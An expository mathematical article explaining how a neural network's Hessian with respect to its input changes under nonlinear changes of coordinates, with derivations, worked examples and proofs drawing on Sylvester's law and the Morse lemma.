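# How the Hessian of a neural network with respect to its input changes under nonlinear changes of coordinates

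## Second derivatives of a network with respect to its input

The Hessian of a function is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describe how the function's slope changes from place to place. A neural network is a function from a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, to an output. Researchers compute its Hessian with respect to the input to measure how sharply the output bends near a given image, or how strongly two features interact. The entries of this matrix depend on the coordinates used for the input. For example, a lender may record income in dollars or as a logarithm, and the same network, making the same predictions, will have different second derivatives in each case. A nonlinear change of coordinates like this one does more than rescale the second derivatives. It also adds a term that depends on the first derivatives, which raises the question of how much of a measured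 Hessian is due to the network and how much to the choice of coordinates.

### The second-order expansion

Write x = (x₁, …, x_d) for the input and f(x) for one number that the network computes from it. This may be a logit, the raw score of a class before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities, or it may be the loss, the error measure that training reduces. The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of first derivatives ∂f/∂x_i. The input Hessian H(x) is the d × d matrix with entries ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j. Both appear in the second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates f after a small displacement δ:

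f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀH(x)δ

The gradient gives the straight-line prediction and the Hessian gives the first correction to it.

A diagonal entry of H measures how the slope in one feature changes as that feature changes. An off-diagonal entry, or mixed partial, measures how the slope in one feature changes as another feature changes, and researchers read it as an interaction. For f = x₁x₂ the mixed partial is 1, since the effect of raising x₁ grows with x₂. For f = x₁² + x₂² it is 0, since the effects of the two features add. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi et al., 2023) defines a local pairwise interaction as the mixed partial and keeps its sign, which distinguishes features that reinforce each other from features that weaken each other.

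Where the second derivatives of f are continuous, H is symmetric and has d real eigenvalues with perpendicular eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue is the second derivative of f along its unit eigenvector, and so measures how f bends in that direction. For example, the Hessian of x₁x₂ has eigenvalues +1 and −1. This function bends upwards along the diagonal where both features rise together and downwards along the diagonal where one rises as the other falls. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, call the eigenvalues of the loss Hessian its curvature profile. CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so the profile has 3,072 entries, only a few of which were large in the paper's networks.

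The full matrix is unwieldy for larger images. Torop and colleagues estimate that it has about 10¹⁰ entries for ImageNet photographs. Researchers therefore often compute only Hessian-vector products Hz, which measure how the gradient changes along a chosen direction z. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) applies such products to the activations inside a network and combines several directions to recover a structured map of curvature without computing the full matrix.

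Most of the deep-learning literature on Hessians concerns the weight Hessian rather than the input Hessian. The weight Hessian is the N × N matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's N parameters, with the data held fixed. *Can Hessian-Based Insights Support Fault Diagnosis in Attention-based Models?* (2025) uses it to look for faults in attention-based models, and an older debate is about whether networks generalise better when this matrix is small at the end of training. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) challenged that idea by showing that the weights of certain networks can be rescaled, without changing their predictions, to make the largest eigenvalue of a non-zero weight Hessian arbitrarily large. The input Hessian raises a related problem in input space, under conditions that are less favourable, as explained below.

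### Relabelling the inputs

A change of coordinates x = φ(y) is a smooth relabelling of the inputs that has a smooth inverse. It gives each input x a new list of numbers y, and the network f(x) becomes f(φ(y)). A simple example is taking the logarithm of a positive feature in a table, where y = log x and x = eʸ.

Digital images supply another. Image files rarely store light intensity itself. Under the common sRGB standard a file holds a gamma-encoded value y between 0 and 1, from which software recovers the intensity as x = ((y + 0.055)/1.055)^2.4, apart from a short linear stretch near black. A stored value of 0.5 stands for only about 21% of full intensity. (The two pieces of the curve meet with a very slight jump in slope, so strictly speaking it is smooth only on either side of the join.)

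One can also describe a colour by hue, saturation and brightness instead of red, green and blue. This change of coordinates works only locally, because a grey has no hue, just as the centre of a circle has no angle. The usual formulas also have kinks where channels are equal, because they depend on which channel is largest and which is smallest.

The latent code of a generative model, the list of numbers from which the model produces an image, requires similar caution. In a normalizing flow, which is made of invertible layers, the code has as many numbers as the image and is a full set of coordinates. A decoder that turns 100 numbers into a photograph can at best label the points of a 100-dimensional surface within the space of all images, so second derivatives with respect to its code describe the network only along that surface.

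These relabellings do not change the function. An applicant with an income of $50,000 receives the same score whether the form records 50,000 or its natural logarithm, 10.82. Accuracy and the set of images on the boundary between two classes also stay the same. The trained network is kept fixed here, since retraining it on logarithms would generally produce a different function.

Second derivatives depend on the choice of coordinates because they compare slopes at evenly spaced points on a straight path, and a nonlinear change of coordinates alters which points are evenly spaced and which paths are straight. For example, the midpoint between incomes of $20,000 and $80,000 is $50,000 on the dollar scale and $40,000 on the logarithmic scale. A score of 3 log x, where x is income in dollars, has second derivative −3/x² with respect to x and 0 with respect to log x.

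The gradient also changes, according to the chain rule. Let the Jacobian J be the matrix of first derivatives ∂x_k/∂y_i, so that a small displacement δy in the new coordinates corresponds to Jδy in the old ones. The gradient ∇f then becomes Jᵀ∇f. In the income example, J is the single number x, and a slope of 3/x per dollar becomes a slope of 3 per log unit. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* applies this to invertible preprocessing such as standardization or whitening, and warns that the size of an input gradient means little without a specified input space.

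A tensor is an array of numbers with a transformation rule, chosen so that whatever the array computes from displacements is the same in every coordinate system. The gradient is a tensor because (Jᵀ∇f)ᵀδy = ∇fᵀ(Jδy), so the predicted first-order change in the output is the same in either set of coordinates. For a matrix B that takes two displacements u and v and returns uᵀBv, the tensor rule replaces B with JᵀBJ, using the Jacobian once for each displacement. The input Hessian looks like such a matrix, but under a nonlinear φ it generally gains an extra term that combines the gradient with the second derivatives of φ.

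A metric defines lengths and angles. At each input it is a symmetric matrix G with positive eigenvalues, and the squared length of a small displacement δ is δᵀGδ. Ordinary distance between lists of pixel values corresponds to G = I, the identity matrix. Lengths should not depend on the choice of coordinates, so G obeys the tensor rule, and the identity in x becomes JᵀJ in y. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) treats the same issue for weights. It traces many inconsistencies to a metric that people implicitly take to be the identity, drop from the notation and then forget to transform. The eigenvalues of H involve the same implicit choice of metric, because "unit eigenvector" presupposes a notion of length.

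A critical point is an input where the gradient is zero, such as a peak, the bottom of a valley or a saddle. All other points are regular points. Because J is invertible, Jᵀ∇f is zero exactly where ∇f is, so a point that is critical in one coordinate system is critical in all of them. Training moves the weights towards a minimum of the loss, where, as Kristiadi and colleagues note, the weight Hessian obeys the tensor rule. No comparable process moves photographs towards the critical points of a logit, so there is little reason to expect real images to be critical points, or the input Hessian to obey the tensor rule at them.

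### Networks without second derivatives

Many networks have second derivatives that are zero at almost every input. The ReLU function, max(0, t), replaces negative numbers with zero. A network of ReLUs and linear layers divides the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit has the form aᵀx + b, whose Hessian is zero. The slope jumps on the facets between regions, so the ordinary second derivative does not exist there.

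A piecewise linear network still bends, but only at the facets where its linear regions meet. *Delaunay-Triangulation-Based Learning with Hessian Total-Variation Regularization* (2022) points out that weak derivatives, defined through integrals against smooth test functions, extend the Hessian to piecewise linear functions. For a single ReLU, whose slope steps from 0 to 1, the weak second derivative is a spike of total weight 1 at the kink. Aziznejad, Campos and Unser (2021), in *Measuring Complexity of Learning Schemes Using Hessian-Schatten Total Variation*, add up such spikes along all the facets to measure a network's complexity. Their total reflects the changes in slope between neighbouring regions. Shifting or rotating the input leaves the total unchanged, and scaling the input uniformly only multiplies it by a factor. They make no such claim for nonlinear changes of coordinates.

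Unlike the logits, the loss can have a non-zero input Hessian within a single linear region. There the logits are z = Ax + b, and the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is a smooth curved function of z. Its input Hessian is therefore AᵀMA, where M holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) states more generally that if every layer is locally affine, only the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian remains. For a convex loss this part has no negative eigenvalues, and with ten classes and cross-entropy it has at most nine non-zero ones, however many pixels the image has. It depends only on the loss function and one linear piece of the network, so it doesn't describe how the network bends from one piece to the next.

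To capture that bending, researchers can replace the ReLU with the softplus function, s(t) = (1/β) log(1 + e^{βt}), which rounds off the ReLU's kink, more tightly the larger β is. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made this swap because their search for images with misleading explanations needed second derivatives, and then tested the images on the original ReLU network. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, make the same swap, without retraining, to compute feature interactions. The second derivative of softplus is a bump of height β/4, width of order 1/β and area 1, so the swap spreads each neuron's jump in slope over a band around its kink. The resulting Hessian measures how close the input is to each neuron's kink, and it depends heavily on β. As β grows, the Hessian tends to zero at points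 inside a linear region and generally grows without limit at points on a facet.

For a single neuron, β nearly corresponds to a radius around the image. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the softplus gradient equals the ReLU gradient averaged over bell-shaped noise. Their proof covers only one layer, and for deeper networks they report just a visual similarity between the two kinds of smoothed gradient.

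Finite differences leave the network alone and compare gradients a small but definite distance apart:

Hz ≈ (∇f(x + hz) − ∇f(x)) / h

For a smooth function, this finite difference is the average of the Hessian along the segment from x to x + hz, applied to z. For a ReLU logit, it is the sum of the slope jumps at the facets the segment crosses, divided by h, or zero if the segment crosses none. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who apply it to the loss, regard a finite h as an advantage. They study adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that make a classifier err, and these have a definite size, so bending on a far finer scale may be irrelevant. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, use finite differences for decision boundaries. They acknowledge that the curvature of a ReLU boundary is, analytically, "either zero or undefined" everywhere,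 and that they are measuring the curvature of an implicit smooth approximation to it.

Torop and colleagues make the approximation explicit with Gaussian smoothing. They replace f(x) by its average over random displacements δ from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, and take the Hessian of that average. By extending Stein's lemma, they prove that this smoothed Hessian equals the expected value of Σ⁻¹δ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ. To estimate it, one draws displacements, computes the gradient at each displaced point, averages the products and symmetrizes the result. Averaging the Hessians at the displaced points would not work, because nearly all of them are zero. When the displacements have standard deviation σ in every direction and the number of dimensions d is large, most have length close to σ√d, so a user interested in radius r can set σ = r/√d.

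A toy experiment in the same paper compares Gaussian smoothing, controlled by σ, with softplus smoothing, controlled by β. The team trained a six-layer network to memorise the function Kx₁x₂, with K equal to 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants of the plane, and estimated the mixed partial at the origin. Gaussian smoothing gave roughly the average of the four values, 2.5, at all but the smallest σ. The softplus estimate was close to 2.5 only over a narrow range of β. The average is the right answer only if all four quadrants should count equally, but Gaussian smoothing at least makes the weighting explicit.

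The smoothed expansion also predicts the network's outputs more accurately. On CIFAR-10 logits, within a radius of 0.25, its mean squared error was 0.00098, compared with 0.0021 for the softplus expansion and 0.013 for the Gaussian-smoothed gradient without a Hessian. It had the lowest error in all 18 combinations of dataset, output and radius, even though the team tried only three values of σ and over a hundred of β.

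A change of coordinates affects these settings differently. Both h and σ set distances in the input space. Noise with equal spread in stored pixel values has unequal spread in light intensity, so smoothing before the change of coordinates produces a different function from smoothing after it. The parameter β acts inside the network, after φ, so the softplus network remains the same function in any coordinates, although its Hessian still changes.

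### Uses of the input Hessian

Much of the work on these matrices measures the curvature of decision boundaries, penalizes curvature during training, or scores interactions between features. Boundary curvature is how fast the surface between two classes bends away from its tangent plane, and Jetley and colleagues use it to look for the directions in which a classifier is easiest to fool. A curvature penalty is a term in the training loss that grows with the input Hessian, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use one to make networks harder to fool. Interaction scores use the mixed partials. Janizek and colleagues integrate these between a reference input and the input they want to explain, and interpret the result as the joint contribution of two features to the prediction.

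## Derivation of the transformation law

Boundary curvature, curvature penalties and interaction scores all use second derivatives taken in one set of coordinates, usually the stored pixel values. The chain rule and the product rule give the same network's Hessian in another set.

### Differentiating twice

Let x = φ(y), and write f̃(y) = f(φ(y)) for the network as a function of the new coordinates. By the chain rule, entry i of the new gradient Jᵀ∇f is

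∂f̃/∂y_i = Σ_k (∂f/∂x_k)(∂φ_k/∂y_i)

Each summand is a product of two factors, and both can vary with y. The slope ∂f/∂x_k varies because moving y also moves the point x at which one takes the slope. The Jacobian entry ∂φ_k/∂y_i varies unless φ is affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant. Differentiating again, with respect to y_j, therefore requires the product rule:

∂²f̃/∂y_i∂y_j = Σ_k (∂/∂y_j of ∂f/∂x_k)(∂φ_k/∂y_i) + Σ_k (∂f/∂x_k)(∂²φ_k/∂y_i∂y_j)

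A second use of the chain rule replaces "∂/∂y_j of ∂f/∂x_k" with Σ_l (∂²f/∂x_k∂x_l)(∂φ_l/∂y_j). The sum that contains it is then entry (i, j) of JᵀHJ, and the whole matrix is

H̃ = JᵀHJ + Σ_k (∂f/∂x_k) ∇²φ_k

Here H and the slopes are evaluated at x = φ(y), and ∇²φ_k is the Hessian of the k-th old coordinate as a function of the new ones. *Chain Rules for Hessian and Higher Derivatives Made Easy by Tensor Calculus* (Skorski, 2019) gives the law in this matrix form. The tensor rule gives the term JᵀHJ. The sum over k is the gradient term, which arises when the product rule differentiates the Jacobian rather than the slope.

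The gradient term vanishes at a critical point, where every ∂f/∂x_k is zero. It also vanishes everywhere if φ is affine, since every ∇²φ_k is then zero. It can also vanish by coincidence, for example if the only nonlinear components of φ are ones to which f is insensitive at that point. An affine change can still change the Hessian's entries. In an example from Kristiadi and colleagues, tripling every coordinate turns the Hessian of a sum of squares from 2I into (2/9)I, as the tensor rule requires.

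In *Why is the Hessian of a function well-defined*, Couto carries out the same derivation for two overlapping coordinate systems on a manifold, a space that may need several such systems to cover it. Couto shows that at a critical point, vᵀHw has the same value in both systems for any two displacements v and w. At other points, the Hessian depends on the coordinates unless one adds further structure to the space to define it.

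### Two functions with the same Hessian

The effect of the gradient term is easiest to see in two functions with the same Hessian but different gradients. Take f = x₁x₂ and f = (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3) at the point (2, 3), and let the new coordinates be y₁ = log x₁ and y₂ = log x₂. Then x_k = e^{y_k}, and its first and second derivatives with respect to y_k both equal x_k. The Jacobian at this point is diagonal with entries 2 and 3. In the table, semicolons separate matrix rows.

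| At (2, 3) | f = x₁x₂ | f = (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 2) | (0, 0) |
| H | (0, 1; 1, 0) | (0, 1; 1, 0) |
| Eigenvalues of H | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 |
| JᵀHJ | (0, 6; 6, 0) | (0, 6; 6, 0) |
| Gradient term | (6, 0; 0, 6) | (0, 0; 0, 0) |
| H̃ | (6, 6; 6, 6) | (0, 6; 6, 0) |
| Eigenvalues of H̃ | 0 and 12 | −6 and 6 |

For the product x₁x₂, the gradient term is 3 × 2 in the first diagonal entry and 2 × 3 in the second. Direct calculation confirms the total, because x₁x₂ = e^{y₁+y₂}, and all four second derivatives of this function equal the function itself, which is 6 here. One eigenvalue is zero because multiplying one feature by some factor and dividing the other by the same factor leaves the product unchanged, so f̃ is constant in that direction. In the original coordinates, adding t to one feature and subtracting it from the other gives (2 + t)(3 − t), which curves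 downwards. For the function with zero gradient, the eigenvalues change in size but keep their signs, which the next section proves in general.

The two functions differ by 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6, which is linear in x, so they have the same H at every point. J is also the same for both, but H̃ differs. H̃ therefore cannot be computed from H and J alone; the gradient is also needed.

In *A Geometric Theory of Higher-Order Automatic Differentiation*, Betancourt (2018) concludes that the array of second partial derivatives "is not a well-posed differential operator". The well-defined object in Betancourt's treatment is the 2-jet, the class of all functions with the same Taylor expansion up to second order at a point. Two functions that agree to second order in one coordinate system agree to second order in all of them. The value, gradient and Hessian together therefore describe a coordinate-independent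 object, even though the Hessian alone does not.

### Curvature from a linear function

In some coordinates the gradient term is the entire Hessian. The function f = x₁ + x₂ is a flat, tilted plane with H = 0. In polar coordinates x₁ = r cos θ and x₂ = r sin θ, so f̃ = r(cos θ + sin θ). Its second derivative in r is 0, its second derivative in θ is −r(cos θ + sin θ), and its mixed partial is

∂²f̃/∂r∂θ = cos θ − sin θ

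This mixed partial is 1 at θ = 0°, 0 at 45° and −1 at 90°. A researcher who reads mixed partials as interactions would report that radius and angle reinforce each other at 0°, do not interact at 45° and weaken each other at 90°, even though the two features simply add in the original coordinates.

For a ReLU logit aᵀx + b inside a linear region, the gradient term is likewise the whole Hessian:

H̃ = Σ_k a_k ∇²φ_k

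A ReLU logit therefore has a zero Hessian in pixel coordinates and in affine functions of them, but not in general. Suppose a network takes stored sRGB values as input, but we differentiate its logit with respect to light intensity. For a channel stored at 0.5, the second derivative of the stored value with respect to intensity is about −2.9, so the corresponding diagonal entry of H̃ is about −2.9a_k. The off-diagonal entries stay at zero because the sRGB curve acts on each channel separately. Hue and saturation mix the channels and behave much like an angle and a radius, so they generally produce non-zero off-diagonal entries as well.

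The usual remedy for vanishing interaction scores is to smooth the network, as Janizek and colleagues do. *H-Sets* (2026), which uses Hessians to find groups of interacting pixels, also smooths the ReLU, but with a different curve that it reports is less noisy than softplus. A nonlinear change of coordinates could produce non-zero scores without smoothing. But inside a linear region those scores would come entirely from the gradient term, and would combine the slopes of a linear function with the shape of φ.

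### What automatic differentiation computes

Automatic differentiation computes derivatives by applying the chain and product rules to each operation in a program. If one adds φ as an extra first layer of the network and computes the Hessian with respect to y, the software returns H̃, including the gradient term, up to rounding error. H and H̃ are therefore each correct in their own coordinates, and the difference between them is not a numerical error.

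Kristiadi and colleagues make this point about weights. Away from a minimum, automatic differentiation works correctly but still gives a Hessian that breaks the tensor rule. The usual libraries cannot track the Christoffel symbols, the extra quantities that would cancel the gradient term. Betancourt adds that most programs compute higher derivatives by applying first-order methods repeatedly. This is convenient, but it can obscure which operator the program is computing, because it mixes higher-order derivatives with lower-order ones.

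A worked example by Skorski shows how large the gradient term can be. The Rosenbrock function, a standard test for optimization methods, is

f = (1 − x₁)² + 100(x₁² − x₂)²

The Rosenbrock function, (1 − x₁)² + 100(x₂ − x₁²)², has a curved valley with its lowest point at (1, 1). Skorski substitutes x₁ = y₁ and x₂ = y₁² − y₂, which turns the function into the quadratic (1 − y₁)² + 100y₂². The Hessian in y is diagonal with entries 2 and 200 everywhere. The Hessian in x varies, and at x = (0, 1) it is diagonal with entries −398 and 200. JᵀHJ has the same entries at that point, and the gradient term adds 400 to the first, giving 2, so the curvature along the first coordinate changes from strongly negative to slightly positive.

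The difference affects any algorithm that uses the Hessian. Newton's method takes the step −H⁻¹∇f to the critical point of the second-order approximation. From (0, 1), a Newton step in the y coordinates lands exactly on the minimum. A step in the x coordinates lands near (−0.005, 0), which is in the valley but far from its lowest point. Both calculations use exact derivatives. A blog post, *The Invariance of the Hessian and Its Eigenvalues, Determinant, and Trace*, says Newton's method depends on the coordinates because it omits the Christoffel correction.

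By contrast, rewriting the network's weights without changing the function it computes leaves the input Hessian unchanged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) studies such rewritings. In a transformer, multiplying an attention head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c changes the gradients with respect to those weights but not the outputs. Kim used weight gradients to decide which heads to remove from two equivalent versions of a sentiment classifier, and the pruned versions reached 50.92% and 94.84% accuracy. Kim notes that input gradients do not have this problem because they depend only on the function. The same reasoning applies to second derivatives, so the input Hessian is determined by the function and the input coordinates together.

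### Comparing the Hessian with the gradient

How much the gradient term matters in practice depends on its size relative to JᵀHJ. A convenient starting point is the form of the law in *Efficient Ptychography Reconstruction using the Hessian operator* (2025), a paper on recovering images from diffraction patterns. It applies the second derivative to two displacements v and w:

vᵀH̃w = (Jv)ᵀH(Jw) + ∇fᵀq(v, w)

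Here q(v, w) is the vector whose k-th entry is vᵀ∇²φ_k w. If a point moves with constant velocity v in the new coordinates, its velocity in the old coordinates is Jv and its acceleration is q(v, v). The gradient term is then the dot product of the gradient of f with this acceleration. If the path curves uphill, f rises faster than it would along a straight path.

A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so the gradient term along v is at most ‖∇f‖ times ‖q(v, v)‖. Let the bending κ of φ at a point be the largest value of ‖q(v, v)‖/‖Jv‖² over all non-zero v. Rescaling y leaves κ unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. This gives the bound

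size of gradient term along v ≤ κ ‖∇f‖ ‖Jv‖²

For comparison, (Jv)ᵀH(Jv) is at most ‖H‖ ‖Jv‖² in size, where ‖H‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of H, and it reaches this value in some direction. The practical test is therefore to compute the ratio

ρ = ‖H‖ / ‖∇f‖

and compare it with κ for each coordinate system that a researcher could plausibly have used. Both are measured per unit of length in x, so the comparison does not depend on the unit. If ρ is much larger than κ, the change of coordinates can only slightly alter the network's strongest bending. If ρ is similar to κ or smaller, the gradient term may be as large as JᵀHJ or larger. The word "plausibly" is essential, since one can always invent a φ that bends sharply enough to fail the test at a regular point.

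For a componentwise change, κ is the largest value of |φ_k″|/(φ_k′)² among the features. With logarithms, the ratio is 1/x_k, so κ = 1/2 at the point (2, 3). The function x₁x₂ has ρ = 1/√13 ≈ 0.28 there and fails the test, which is consistent with its gradient term, which had the same norm as JᵀHJ.

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, measure this ratio under the name normalized curvature, except that they add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. They wanted a measure of non-linearity that does not grow when the function is multiplied by a constant, but their figures can also be used for the size test. For the loss of a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-100 test images, with a sharp softplus in place of the ReLU, the average ratio was 271 after standard training and 25 for the network with the strongest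 combination of penalties.

We can compare these figures with the bending in the conversion from stored sRGB values to light intensity, which is 1.4/(u + 0.055) for a channel with stored value u. This is 1.3 at white, 2.5 at mid-grey and nearly 15 just above the linear segment at the dark end. If the images ran from 0 to 1, the bound would allow a gradient term of about 5% of the largest eigenvalue for the standard network and nearly 60% for the heavily penalized one. Penalties that reduce a network's curvature therefore also make its Hessian more sensitive to the choice of coordinates.

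The bound is loose for gamma encoding because the sRGB curve acts on each channel separately, so each channel's slope is multiplied only by that channel's own bending. The standard network's average gradient norm was 19.7. If the gradient were spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values, each slope would be about 0.35. Multiplying by 15 gives roughly 5, compared with an average Hessian norm of about 6,060. The same estimate for the penalized network is 2.6, compared with 154. Real gradients are not spread evenly, so the true figures lie between these estimates and the bound, but gamma encoding probably has little effect on the largest eigenvalue in either network. This argument does not apply to coordinates that mix many pixels, such as the code of a normalizing flow, so a researcher would have to measure their bending.

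Passing the test also doesn't show that the gradient term is small relative to the smaller eigenvalues. Only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large in the networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied, so a gradient term that barely affects the largest could still outweigh most of the others. An unsmoothed ReLU logit has ρ = 0 inside each linear region, so it fails the test if the coordinates bend at all. A smoothed logit's ratio depends on β or σ, so the test result also depends on the smoothing.

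### Rescaling the output

Researchers also choose how to express the output. They may differentiate a logit, a probability or a loss, which are often functions of one another. Let s be a smooth function of one number, and replace f by s(f). The chain rule gives the new gradient s′(f)∇f, and applying the product rule to it gives

∇²(s(f)) = s′(f) H + s″(f) ∇f∇fᵀ

where ∇f∇fᵀ is the matrix of all products of two slopes. The extra term again vanishes at critical points, and everywhere if s is affine. It also contributes nothing along a direction in which f has zero slope, so there the rescaling only multiplies the second derivative by s′.

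Rescaling the output can remove an interaction. The function x₁x₂ has mixed partial 1, but its logarithm, log x₁ + log x₂, has mixed partial 0. At (2, 3), the s′H term in the rule is 1/6 and the extra term is −6/36, so they cancel. Whether the two features interact therefore depends on whether their effects on the output are measured as differences or as ratios.

Consider a two-class ReLU network with a single logit, which equals z = aᵀx + b on one linear piece. The Hessian on that piece depends on whether we differentiate the logit, the probability or the loss. Let p = 1/(1 + e^{−z}) be the probability of the correct class, and suppose that p = 0.9. The logit is flat, with Hessian 0. The probability bends downwards along a, with Hessian p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)aaᵀ = −0.072aaᵀ. The loss −log p bends upwards along a, with Hessian p(1 − p)aaᵀ = 0.09aaᵀ.

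With more classes, the softmax replaces s. All the curvature of a ReLU network's probabilities comes from the softmax. *TASTE* (2026), a method for detecting inputs unlike the training data, uses this to compute the Laplacian, the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, from the first derivatives of the logits and a formula for the softmax, without differentiating through the network twice.

In a smooth network, the logits are also curved functions of the input, so Srinivas and colleagues split the loss Hessian into two parts. One combines the logits' gradients with the curvature of the loss function, and the other contains the logits' own Hessians. They suggest that this decomposition partly explains why penalizing only the size of the gradient reduced the average Hessian norm from about 6,060 to 777 in their experiments. A smaller loss Hessian does not by itself show that the logits have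 become closer to linear.

The output rule also helps with the size test for losses. In the two-class ReLU network, a nearly perfect prediction does not make the loss Hessian any less sensitive to coordinates, even though the gradient of the loss is close to zero. The gradient has norm (1 − p)‖a‖ and the loss Hessian has norm p(1 − p)‖a‖², so both shrink at the same rate as p approaches 1. The ratio of the Hessian norm to the gradient norm is ρ = p‖a‖, so the comparison with κ depends mainly on how steep the logit is.

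## Proofs of what survives a change of coordinates

A property of the Hessian that is the same in every coordinate system depends only on the network. The signature is such a property at a critical point, but at a regular point the Hessian has no such property unless we restrict the changes of coordinates. The proofs below assume that f has continuous derivatives of every order, as a softplus network does.

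### Sylvester's law at critical points

At a critical point the gradient term is zero, so H̃ = JᵀHJ. The signature of a symmetric matrix is the number of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues it has, written (n₊, n₋, n₀). By Sylvester's law of inertia, H and JᵀHJ have the same signature for every invertible J.

A subspace is positive for H if vᵀHv > 0 for every non-zero v in it. The eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues span a positive subspace of dimension n₊. Any subspace of larger dimension shares a non-zero vector with the span of the other eigenvectors, which has dimension d − n₊, and vᵀHv is never positive there. So n₊ is the largest dimension of a positive subspace. Since vᵀH̃v = (Jv)ᵀH(Jv), J maps every subspace that is positive for H̃ to one that is positive for H, and J⁻¹ maps in the other direction. Both maps preserve dimension, so n₊ is the same for H and H̃. By the same argument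 applied to −H, n₋ is also unchanged, and therefore so is n₀ = d − n₊ − n₋.

Only the signature of the matrix survives. Frauenfelder and Nicholls (2020) point out in *The moduli space of gradient flow lines and Morse homology* that one can rotate any symmetric matrix into diagonal form and then rescale each axis until every diagonal entry is 1, −1 or 0. Any two matrices with the same signature are therefore related by some J.

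For example, J = diag(1, 2) turns H = diag(2, −1) into diag(2, −4). The trace goes from 1 to −2, so even its sign can change. The determinant goes from −2 to −8. In general the determinant is multiplied by (det J)², which preserves its sign but not its size. Ostrowski proved in 1959 that if we list the eigenvalues of H and H̃ in increasing order, each new one equals the old one times a factor between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of JᵀJ. So if the eigenvalues of JᵀJ are all close to 1, each eigenvalue of the Hessian at a critical point changes by only a small fraction of its size.

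Adding a metric G makes the sizes of the eigenvalues meaningful. Kristiadi and colleagues show this for the Hessian H with respect to the weights. Where H transforms as a tensor, the eigenvalues, trace and determinant of G⁻¹H stay the same under a change of coordinates, provided that G is transformed too.

### The Morse lemma

Higher derivatives might still carry information that the Hessian lacks. At a nondegenerate critical point, where H has no zero eigenvalue, they carry none that is independent of coordinates. The Morse lemma, as stated in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Morse lemma*, provides coordinates around such a point p in which

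f = f(p) − y₁² − … − y_m² + y_{m+1}² + … + y_d²

Here m, the Morse index, is the number of negative eigenvalues of H. The equation is exact throughout a neighbourhood, so all third and higher derivatives are zero in these coordinates. Two networks with the same output value and the same signature at nondegenerate critical points are locally the same function in different coordinates.

To prove the lemma, place p at the origin. Taylor's theorem with an integral remainder gives

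f(x) = f(0) + xᵀB(x)x, where B(x) = ∫₀¹ (1 − s) H(sx) ds

The matrix B(x) is symmetric, and B(0) = ½H(0). Near the origin, M(x) = B(0)⁻¹B(x) is close to the identity, so a power series gives it a square root C(x) that varies smoothly with x. Because B(0)M = B(x) is symmetric, B(0)M = MᵀB(0). The same relation holds for any power series in M, so B(0)C = CᵀB(0), and hence CᵀB(0)C = B(0)C² = B(x). The new coordinates y = C(x)x therefore give f = f(0) + yᵀB(0)y. Their Jacobian at the origin is C(0) = I, so they have a smooth inverse nearby. A final linear change turns B(0) into a diagonal matrix of 1s and −1s.

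If the Hessian at a critical point is degenerate, it may not determine whether the point is a minimum or a saddle. For example, x₁² + x₂⁴ and x₁² − x₂⁴ have the same Hessian at the origin, with eigenvalues 2 and 0, but the origin is a minimum of the first function and a saddle of the second.

Some networks have no critical points to which these results could apply. Kuehn and Kuntz (2024), in *Analysis of the Geometric Structure of Neural Networks and Neural ODEs*, study fully connected networks with one output, strictly monotone activation functions and weight matrices of full rank. If no layer is wider than the one before it, the gradient is never zero. Backpropagation computes this gradient by starting from 1 at the output and multiplying by activation slopes and transposed weight matrices. The slopes are non-zero, and each transposed matrix sends non-zero vectors to non-zero vectors because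 it has full rank and its output has at least as many dimensions as its input. Such a network therefore cannot have a local maximum or minimum. Kuehn and Kuntz show that if its domain contains a ball of radius r around a given point, its error in approximating the squared distance from that point is at least r²/2 somewhere in the domain.

The network can have critical points when its layers first widen beyond the number of inputs and then narrow. For almost all weights, these critical points are nondegenerate. A narrow layer between two wider ones can produce degenerate critical points.

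The University of Toronto's *1341HS Morse Theory* notes prove that nondegenerate critical points are also isolated. An image drawn from any distribution with a probability density therefore has probability zero of being one. The results about regular points matter more for the inputs that researchers measure.

### Erasing the Hessian at a regular point

At a regular point, at least one slope is non-zero, say ∂f/∂x₁. Use the network's output as the first coordinate and keep the others:

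y₁ = f(x), y₂ = x₂, …, y_d = x_d

The matrix of first derivatives of y with respect to x has determinant ∂f/∂x₁. This is not zero, so by the inverse function theorem y is a valid set of coordinates near the point. In these coordinates f̃(y) = y₁, whose Hessian is zero throughout the neighbourhood. Every smooth function is therefore linear in suitable coordinates near a regular point, and its level sets, including any decision boundary, are flat in those coordinates.

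For f = x₁x₂ at (2, 3), take y₁ = x₁x₂ and y₂ = x₂, so that x₁ = y₁/y₂. The two parts of the new Hessian are

JᵀHJ = (0, 1/3; 1/3, −4/3)
gradient term = (0, −1/3; −1/3, 4/3)

and they cancel exactly.

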